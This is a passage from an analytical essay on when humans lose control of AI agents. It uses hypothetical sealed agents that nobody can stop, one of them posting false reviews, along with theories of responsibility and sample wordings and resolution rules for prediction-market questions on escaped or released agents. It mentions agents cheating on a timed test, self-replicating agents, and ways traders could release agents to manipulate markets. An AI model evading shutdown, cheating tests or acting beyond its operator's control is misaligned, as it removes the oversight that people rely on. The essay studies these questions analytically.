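The conclusion seems right, but the date is wrong. Viktor's ability to stop the agent didn't change in October. If losing control depended on his wishes, he would count as having lost it when he made peace with Elena, but no longer if they quarreled again in November, and once more if they made up at Christmas. It makes more sense to say that he lost control in August and found out in October, like the hobbyist who lost her only password and noticed a month later.

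*Reframing AI Loss of Control* explains both dates. It counts the ability to change a goal, as well as to set one, as part of control. Its example is a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road on the way to the airport and so loses the whole holiday. Viktor became unable to change his agent's goal on 12 August, before he wanted to change it. But the paper also says that a person can keep control over a goal they no longer want, and that the loss then occurs among the things they care about more. The agent served Viktor's wish to hurt Elena until October and has since worked against his wish to be her friend. So he lost control of the agent in August and of his friendship with Elena in October.

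Marta's case has only the August date so far. If she stays content to let the agent trade until its money runs out, she will never lose anything she cares about by being unable to stop it.

### The last control point

A position between these leaves intention out altogether:

1. Humans control an agent if at least one of them could stop or redirect it.
2. Whether anyone could do so depends on servers, accounts and keys, and not on what anyone wants.
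3. On 12 August, the last person who could have stopped each agent alone became unable to.
4. Therefore control over both agents ended on 12 August, whatever their operators intended.

This gives the same answer for the trading agent and the bakery agent. It would also give the same answer if Marta had meant to renew her certificate and forgotten. That is a merit, because anyone trying to stop the agent afterwards would face the same problem in each case. It also depends on evidence that an investigator has some chance of finding. (The date again assumes that joint action by the three hosts doesn't count.)

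Theories that explain control through feedback support this position. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who devoted a chapter of *Elbow Room* (1984) to control and self-control, later used the example of a pilot who flies a drone from the ground (Dennett 2019). The pilot can control the drone only because information keeps coming back about what each push of the joystick has done. A gunner can aim a shell but can't control it once it has left the barrel. Viktor's position is between the two, because he can read the false reviews as they appear but can no longer steer the agent.

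Dennett and his colleague Keith Frankish also imagined moving the pilot's controls into the drone one at a time, until it is "no longer under the control of any agent but itself". On this picture, control has passed to the drone rather than disappeared. A sealed agent resembles the drone at the end of this process, though it still has the goal its operator wrote.

One objection is that people often release things they can't get back, and we don't normally say that someone who throws a message in a bottle into the sea has lost control of it. But a bottle doesn't choose what to do next, so the position must be restricted to things that go on making choices, which agents do by definition.

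A harder objection comes from a rival account of control. In a research poster, Kearns proposes that someone controls a state of affairs to the degree that their wants and intentions make it probable and bring it about in the normal way rather than by a fluke. This requires neither feedback nor the ability to stop anything. Suppose the agent had a 20 per cent chance of closing the bakery while a court could still force Viktor to call it off, and has a 60 per cent chance now. By making the agent unstoppable, Viktor has increased his control over the bakery's fate from 0.2 to 0.6, even though he can no longer control the agent. Marta likewise has a good deal of control over what she wanted, an agent that trades without her.

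Kearns's account concerns control over results, while the ability view concerns control over the agent. Comparing them shows why somebody might seal an agent to get their way, and why "the operator gave up control" can mislead when the operator has made sure that nobody, including a judge, can interfere. The ability view is more useful for deciding whether an agent is still under human control and, if not, since when. On Kearns's account, Viktor's agent would count as well controlled for as long as it is likely to ruin Elena.

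### Answering for an agent that nobody can stop

People resist saying that Viktor lost control partly because it sounds like an excuse. Drivers say "I lost control of the car" to explain why a crash wasn't entirely their fault, but it often isn't much of an excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a drunk driver who is in no state to control the car when it crashes. She is still responsible, because she chose to drink while knowing that she would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, that person would be responsible instead. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following responsibility back to an earlier choice.

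Viktor is likewise responsible for a false review posted in November because of what he did in the summer. He can't stop the agent, but only because he arranged it that way. Marta is less responsible, since she set a harmless goal, but she would still have to answer for harm she could have foreseen from an agent that had money and couldn't be stopped. If a hacker had changed the agent's instructions shortly before she sealed it, most of the responsibility would pass to the hacker.

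Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build a theory of "meaningful human control" from this idea and another one. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the worry is that nobody will be answerable for what such weapons do. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
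- *Tracing*: at least one human who helped to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and that other people may rightly hold them to account for it.

A person can meet these conditions from far away and long beforehand, even if the system's goals are bad. In one of their examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war because she wants to make an unlawful attack. Both conditions hold, since the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and she knows what she is doing. Before August, Viktor was in much the same position. His agent was under meaningful human control, though this was bad for Elena.

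Since 12 August, Viktor's agent has been unable to respond to any change in his reasons. Tracking seems to have failed that day, two months before he wanted anything to change, because it depends on what the system *would* do if his reasons were different. A defender of Viktor's continued control could reply that a missile in flight can't respond to its commander's second thoughts either. But a missile flies for minutes, and Viktor's agent has enough money to run for more than eight months. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how much responsiveness is enough depends on the circumstances, so this is a matter of judgement.

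Marta's agent might do better if she had written her reasons into it. If it reliably stopped trading when a trade would cheat somebody, it could go on tracking those reasons without her, and unlike an agent that only watches its balance, it would then be under meaningful human control even though nobody could stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, if Marta's agent only watched its balance, it could look well behaved for as long as honest trades happened to pay best.

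The opposite also happens, when somebody can stop an agent but nobody clearly answers for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in the chain both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use. iLands came close to this, since PawLogic understood its system but disclaimed the emails, and its users may have known nothing about them. Tang's apology helped because it meant that someone who understood the agents was answering for them.

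Courts already treat these matters separately. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link. A prosecutor could easily show what Viktor intended. Marta never thought of the pyramid scheme, so its victims would have a better chance under strict liability, if the law where they live applies it to AI agents.

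The *Overview* argues that companies that develop general-purpose AI should bear legal liability, partly because they have more control over their systems than anyone else. That reason is weak for a downloaded model inside a sealed agent, because neither the model's developer nor Elena can stop it. The developer could have prevented the harm only before it published the model, which is when the *Overview* would require it to show that the risks were minimal.

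The agent itself might still be responsible for what it does. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay about the murderous computer in the film *2001*, Dennett (1996) argued that moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. He saw little sign of these in Deep Blue, the chess computer of the time. Today's language models write fluently about their own beliefs and desires, but, as with Truth Terminal's talk of not wanting to be deleted, the writing is poor evidence that they have any. Dennett also presented this condition as necessary for responsibility, not sufficient. Even if Viktor's agent were responsible for the reviews, Viktor would be no less responsible, just as a man who hires an arsonist is guilty along with the arsonist.

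## Writing and resolving a forecasting question that covers released agents

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about loss of control has to decide, before anyone makes a forecast, whether giving up control of an agent on purpose, as Viktor may have done, counts as losing it. The choice can cost people money, because traders on a prediction market buy shares that pay out only if an event happens. Disputes can arise even over words much less vague than "control". Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* describes a market on the site Polymarket about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The rules didn't define a suit, so traders disagreed about whether any formal-looking outfit would do.

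A writer can exclude released agents, include them, or count one only after a human has tried and failed to stop it. Sample wordings for all three can share these definitions:

> An AI agent is a language model or similar model that software runs in a loop, so it can act without a human prompt at each step. A person or organisation can stop an agent if they could end every running copy of it within seven days without outside help. Asking or ordering someone else to act counts as outside help.

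The last two sentences settle how the question treats joint action. Under them, Marta's agent counts as one that nobody can stop after 12 August, even though her three hosting firms could end it together. A writer who thinks emailing all three firms is easy enough for the agent to count as stoppable should delete "without outside help" and the sentence after it.

### Excluding released agents

> This question resolves Yes if, during the question period, an AI agent gets past a limit that its operator set and meant to keep, and then acts for 72 hours during which nobody can stop it. An agent does not count if its operator told it to break the limit or deliberately left it free to do what it did.

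This wording measures how often safeguards fail badly. A released agent can still qualify by breaking a limit its operator kept in place, such as a spending cap. A writer who wants to count incidents like the Hugging Face break-in should drop the 72-hour condition, since OpenAI may have been able to stop its agents all along. The wording excludes an agent like Marta's, however much trouble it causes. It also requires the resolver to find out what the operator intended.

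Several real questions exclude releases in some way. Most are on Manifold, a site where users write the questions and bet mainly with play money. One of them, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026. It resolves No if the AI was "operating as designed (even if harmful)" or if people misused it. But its definition of loss of control also covers an AI that "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". If Marta's agent ran a pyramid scheme that cost its victims $200 million, the definition would seem to include it, but the question would still resolve No if a trading agent that invents a fraud counts as operating as designed.

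Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* counts any major AI "not trained to cause harm" that causes or attempts significant harm. On 2 April 2023 its author added that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both major enough. Three days later ChaosGPT, which ran on one of them, began trying to destroy humanity. Nobody had trained the model to do that, so on a literal reading the question could have resolved Yes. But the author also wrote that the question was about AI developing harmful goals spontaneously, which points to No, because the operator had typed in ChaosGPT's goals. The question should have excluded AIs instructed to cause harm as well as those trained to do so.

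An exclusion can also be too broad. Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes incidents in which operators knew of the risks and ignored them. Almost anyone who releases an agent on purpose knows it might misbehave, so a reckless release that killed millions might not count.

Other questions exclude harm that people intended, but not agents that people released on purpose. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* counts an agent that company insiders started on purpose, as long as nobody meant it to do damage. Manifold's *Before 2030, will an AI system scam someone*, copied from Metaculus, allows even the instruction to make $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES", but the scam must be the AI's own idea. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* allows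 the instruction "improve our security" but not an order to hack a particular system. Under this approach, a pyramid scheme that Marta's agent thought of would count, but the false reviews that Viktor ordered would not.

### Including released agents

> This question resolves Yes if, during the question period, an AI agent acts for 30 consecutive days while nobody can stop it. The reason does not matter, so an agent counts even if its operator deliberately made it impossible to stop.

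The clearest existing clause about deliberate release is in a Metaculus question, which Manifold's *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* reproduces. To resolve Yes, an AI system must copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least ten of the devices must belong to someone other than the owner of the rest, and at least one copy must go on to copy itself. The fine print allows for "an accident or an intentional release".

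The replication also "must not rely on continued human control", so an agent that needed a signal from its operator to keep spreading would not count. But the clause doesn't require that the operator be unable to stop the agent. If someone released an agent that spread without their help, and kept a stop certificate but never used it, the question could still resolve Yes.

Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* also counts a virus that a malicious person designs. It applies "user intent" to whoever uses the newly infected hardware, not to the AI's original user. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which resolved No, also depended on the will of the computers' owners. This usefully avoids arguments about the operator's state of mind, since the owner of an infected computer can say whether they agreed. But it works only for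 agents that spread by breaking in, so it would not cover Marta's agent, which ran on servers whose owners had willingly rented them out.

A question writer can also include released agents by accident. Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated* concerned OpenClaw agents, which were called Clawdbot in early 2026. The agent had to send data to another computer "without direct human instruction or approval at the time". Nearly any unattended agent could meet the quoted condition, because an operator who has switched off approval gives none at the time. The title suggests an agent that copies itself to a new host, but the criteria only required it to send out data.

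No known Polymarket question has a clause about deliberate release.

### Counting a release after a failed attempt to stop it

> Resolves Yes if, during the question period, someone tries to stop an AI agent and at least one copy is still acting seven days later. The person must have had at least one realistic way of stopping it and must have tried every one they had. Operators, hosting firms and companies that serve the agent's model can qualify, but a stranger who asks the agent to stop does not. An attempt does not count if the person making it expected it to fail. The agent counts whether or not its operator released it on purpose.

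This wording measures how often people want to stop an agent and find that they can't. A failed attempt is easier to verify than the mere absence of anyone with a password, because it leaves emails, closure notices and dates. The wording misses agents that nobody wants to stop, and it dates loss of control later than the ability view does. Viktor became unable to stop his agent in August but didn't try until October, so a question that closed on 30 September would resolve No.

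The nearest real example is Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for the questions AI experts thought most informative about catastrophic risk. It resolves Yes if developers have "attempted" to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million, after it showed power-seeking behaviour such as taking control of a crypto wallet. The attempt counts whether or not it succeeds. The question therefore measures how alarmed developers become, and it would resolve Yes even if a company calmly switched off a misbehaving model. The $5 million minimum leaves out most of what hobbyists build.

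A question writer could also use the definition from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, under which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. That would cover an operator who can shut down an agent but can't undo what it has done. It would also be too broad, because it would cover MJ Rathbun's operator merely for being unable to make people forget a blog post they had read, which no human blogger can do either.

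### What the choice does to the probability

The three wordings can lead to very different forecasts from the same view of the world. Suppose agents escape in a way that meets the first wording once a decade on average. If escapes happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^−0.1, or 9.5 per cent. Suppose people also release an average of two agents a year that nobody can stop. The second wording counts both kinds of event, so the rate is 2.1 a year and the probability is 1 − e^−2.1, or 87.8 per cent.

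For the third wording, suppose that people try and fail to stop half of the escaped agents and a tenth of the released ones. The rate is then 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 a year, which gives a probability of 22.1 per cent. All these rates are invented. The last column of the table shows the results if escapes become twice as common and releases stay the same.

| Wording | Events per year | Probability of Yes | Probability if escapes double |
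|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude releases | 0.1 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Include releases | 2.1 | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| Failed attempt to stop | 0.25 | 22.1% | 25.9% |

Under the second wording, a forecaster who learned that escapes had doubled would raise the forecast by about one percentage point. The first event to resolve the question would be an escape only one time in 21. Someone who read "88 per cent chance of loss of control" in a newspaper would probably think it was about AI systems breaking out of laboratories, when it mostly reflects the chance that hobbyists will release agents on purpose.

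The real self-replication question has the same problem. At one point traders on Manifold gave it an 82 per cent chance of resolving yes. Because accidents and releases both count, that figure doesn't show how likely they thought either one was.

The formula assumes that releases don't cluster, but they might. If somebody publishes a kit for sealing agents, there could be thirty releases in one year and none in the next few. For the same average rate, clustering lowers the chance that any particular year has at least one release.

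### Traders who release agents

Including releases creates a second problem, because a trader can make the event happen. Suppose a trader buys 20,000 Yes shares at an average of 15 cents, for $3,000, and then copies what Marta did. Her agent cost $630 in monthly bills before July and $3,600 for its wallet, or $4,230 in all. The agent only has to keep running, and if the question resolves Yes, each share pays a dollar and the trader makes a profit of $12,770.

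Some prediction markets already encourage people to cause the event in question. One Polymarket market was on whether an AI agent from Moltbook would sue a human by the end of February 2026. According to the rules given on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's markets, a court didn't have to recognise the agent as a person, because "the filing itself is sufficient". Anyone able to get papers filed in an agent's name therefore had a reason to try. The market had 1,372 traders and a volume of $663,000.

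Manipulation can also work in the other direction. A trader could release an agent, keep a secret copy of its stop certificate, wait for the price of Yes to jump and then buy No. Producing the certificate would show that the agent could have been stopped all along.

The other two wordings are safer, but traders could still exploit them. Under the first, a trader could deliberately set a flawed limit and present the result as an escape. Under the third, they could arrange an attempt that they knew would fail. The sample wordings forbid both, but the resolver would have to prove what the trader intended. Play money weakens the motive, but some people will do this for fun.

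A high harm threshold is the strongest deterrent to manipulation. To manipulate the Manifold question about major companies, a trader would have to do a billion dollars' worth of damage, bankrupt a company worth more than $10 billion, or halve its market value. Low thresholds deter much less. The $500 minimum in Manifold's scam question is small enough for an accomplice to play the victim. In the self-replication question, ten friends could lend the ten devices that must belong to other people, unless the question also required that the owners had not agreed. But a high threshold excludes the agents that make releases interesting, those that are hard to stop and haven't yet done much harm.

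Another remedy is to ask two questions, one about escapes and one about releases, which takes almost no extra work. A trader who releases an agent then spoils only the question about releases, and the question about escapes still measures whether safeguards hold.

A question's writer can also bar interested parties from trading on it. *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the prediction market Kalshi suspended Mark Robert Moran, a US Senate candidate, for trading on his own campaign, and that he sued the company for $15 million. US regulators have also brought civil cases, still unproven, against a soldier and a Google engineer over alleged insider trading on Polymarket. A ban can be harder to enforce against an agent's operator, who may be anonymous, than against a candidate named on the ballot. The person who wrote the question about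 major companies promised not to trade on it, which is sensible but doesn't bind anyone else.

The question could instead exclude any agent whose operator holds a position in it. The resolver would then have to identify the operator, and a release by someone who stayed anonymous would never count, even if that person held no position.

A separate question about releases is the best default, preferably without real money at stake. If a platform insists on a single question with money at stake, that question should exclude releases or set a high harm threshold.

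### How to resolve the question

The resolver should first establish when the agent started, when each person lost the ability to stop it, when anybody tried to, and when the public found out, because an event can happen before a deadline and become known after it. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold some the week before. Trading was still open, so Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought thousands of shares, expecting them to pay off. Polymarket then announced that the news had come too late, and he lost $35,000.

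Two other traders have sued. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they argue that the sale was the event and the disclosure merely documented it. That disclosure came a few days after the sale, but with a released agent the delay could be months, since a hobbyist may not mention an expired certificate until somebody asks. A question should therefore say that the event must happen by the deadline and that evidence may appear up to, say, 90 days later.

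The resolver then checks the control points, starting with the server. Under the second wording, they can stop once they find one person who can end the agent alone. Under the third, they need to check only the options open to the person who tried to end it, which is usually much quicker.

If someone claims that an attempt to shut down an agent failed, the resolver should ask for a dated record of the attempt from somebody other than the operator, such as a hosting firm's notice that it has closed an account. The resolver should also ask for evidence that the agent acted afterwards. A new post or a signed payment isn't enough to show this, because a human may have the password or a copy of the key. The best evidence would be a second hosting firm's confirmation that the same software was running on its machines a week later.

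The resolver also needs a standard of proof, and existing questions set different ones. The question about major companies requires a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*, which resolved No, suggests a certainty of 90 per cent or more and excludes rumours on Twitter. A resolver who thinks it 70 per cent likely that nobody can stop an agent would answer Yes under the first standard and No under the second.

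The higher standard is a good defence against hoaxes, such as a person posing as a runaway agent. But it also rejects most genuine sealed agents, because nobody can prove that the last certificate is gone. Suppose there are two releases a year and only one in five leaves enough evidence, while every escape does. The rate of confirmable events then falls from 2.1 to 0.5 a year, and the probability of a Yes falls from 87.8 to 39.3 per cent. Because the standard can change the forecast this much, forecasters need to know it before they start.

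If nobody knows who runs an agent, the first two wordings give No by default. Reuters reported in September 2026 that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to swap answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more such sites, and identifies the agents on the wiki only as "believed to be OpenAI's". The first wording gives No because nobody can say whether an agent with an unknown operator broke a limit, and the second because that operator may have a working password. The third can still give Yes if a hosting firm tries to remove the agent and fails.

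A failure to reply should not count as evidence for either side. The resolver can write to the operator, the hosting firms and the model company, allow them 14 days, and then rule on the available evidence. If an unanswered letter could establish that nobody was in control, traders holding Yes shares would profit from the operator's silence, and an operator could buy Yes shares and not reply. If the evidence is thin, the resolver should rule No and publish the reasons. Under Manifold's question about restricted systems, very ambiguous or poorly documented cases similarly tend not to count.

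It also matters who rules on disputes. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on them, and those with more tokens have more votes. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that found at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly one in five disputes. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for AI questions that no clear source can settle. For released agents, the council should include someone who can read server logs and blockchain records, and no member should hold shares in the question.

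If the council finds a gap in the criteria, it should interpret the text as it stood when people made their forecasts and save any new wording for the next question.

### Truth Terminal and Marta's agent under each wording

Suppose that all three questions ran from January 2024 to December 2026, long enough to cover both agents.

| Wording | Truth Terminal | Marta's sealed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude releases | No: it broke no known limit | No: Marta deliberately gave it the freedom it used |
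| Include releases | No: Ayrey could stop it | Yes on 11 September 2026, if the resolver believes her |
| Failed attempt to stop | No: nobody is known to have tried and failed | No: nobody has tried |

Truth Terminal is easy to resolve. Ayrey admitted that he controlled its wallet and X account. A careful resolver would also want evidence that he could shut the model down, though nothing suggests that he couldn't.

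The OpenClaw question used looser wording, counting any agent that acted "without direct human instruction or approval at the time". Under that wording, the posts that seem to have gone out before Ayrey saw them might have been enough for the agent to count.

Marta's agent qualifies under the second wording after 30 days in which no single person could stop it. That period began when her certificate expired on 12 August. The resolver has only her word that she kept no second certificate. If the resolver confirmed everything else and thought she was 80 per cent likely to be telling the truth, the question would resolve Yes under the more-likely-than-not standard and No under the 90 per cent standard.

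Under the third wording, the question resolves No as long as everyone leaves the agent alone. Marta couldn't change that by trying her expired certificate, because she would expect it to fail. The question would resolve Yes if a hosting firm closed its server to end the agent and copies elsewhere kept running for a week. For Viktor's agent, it would resolve Yes if copies were still running a week after two of his hosting firms closed their servers.
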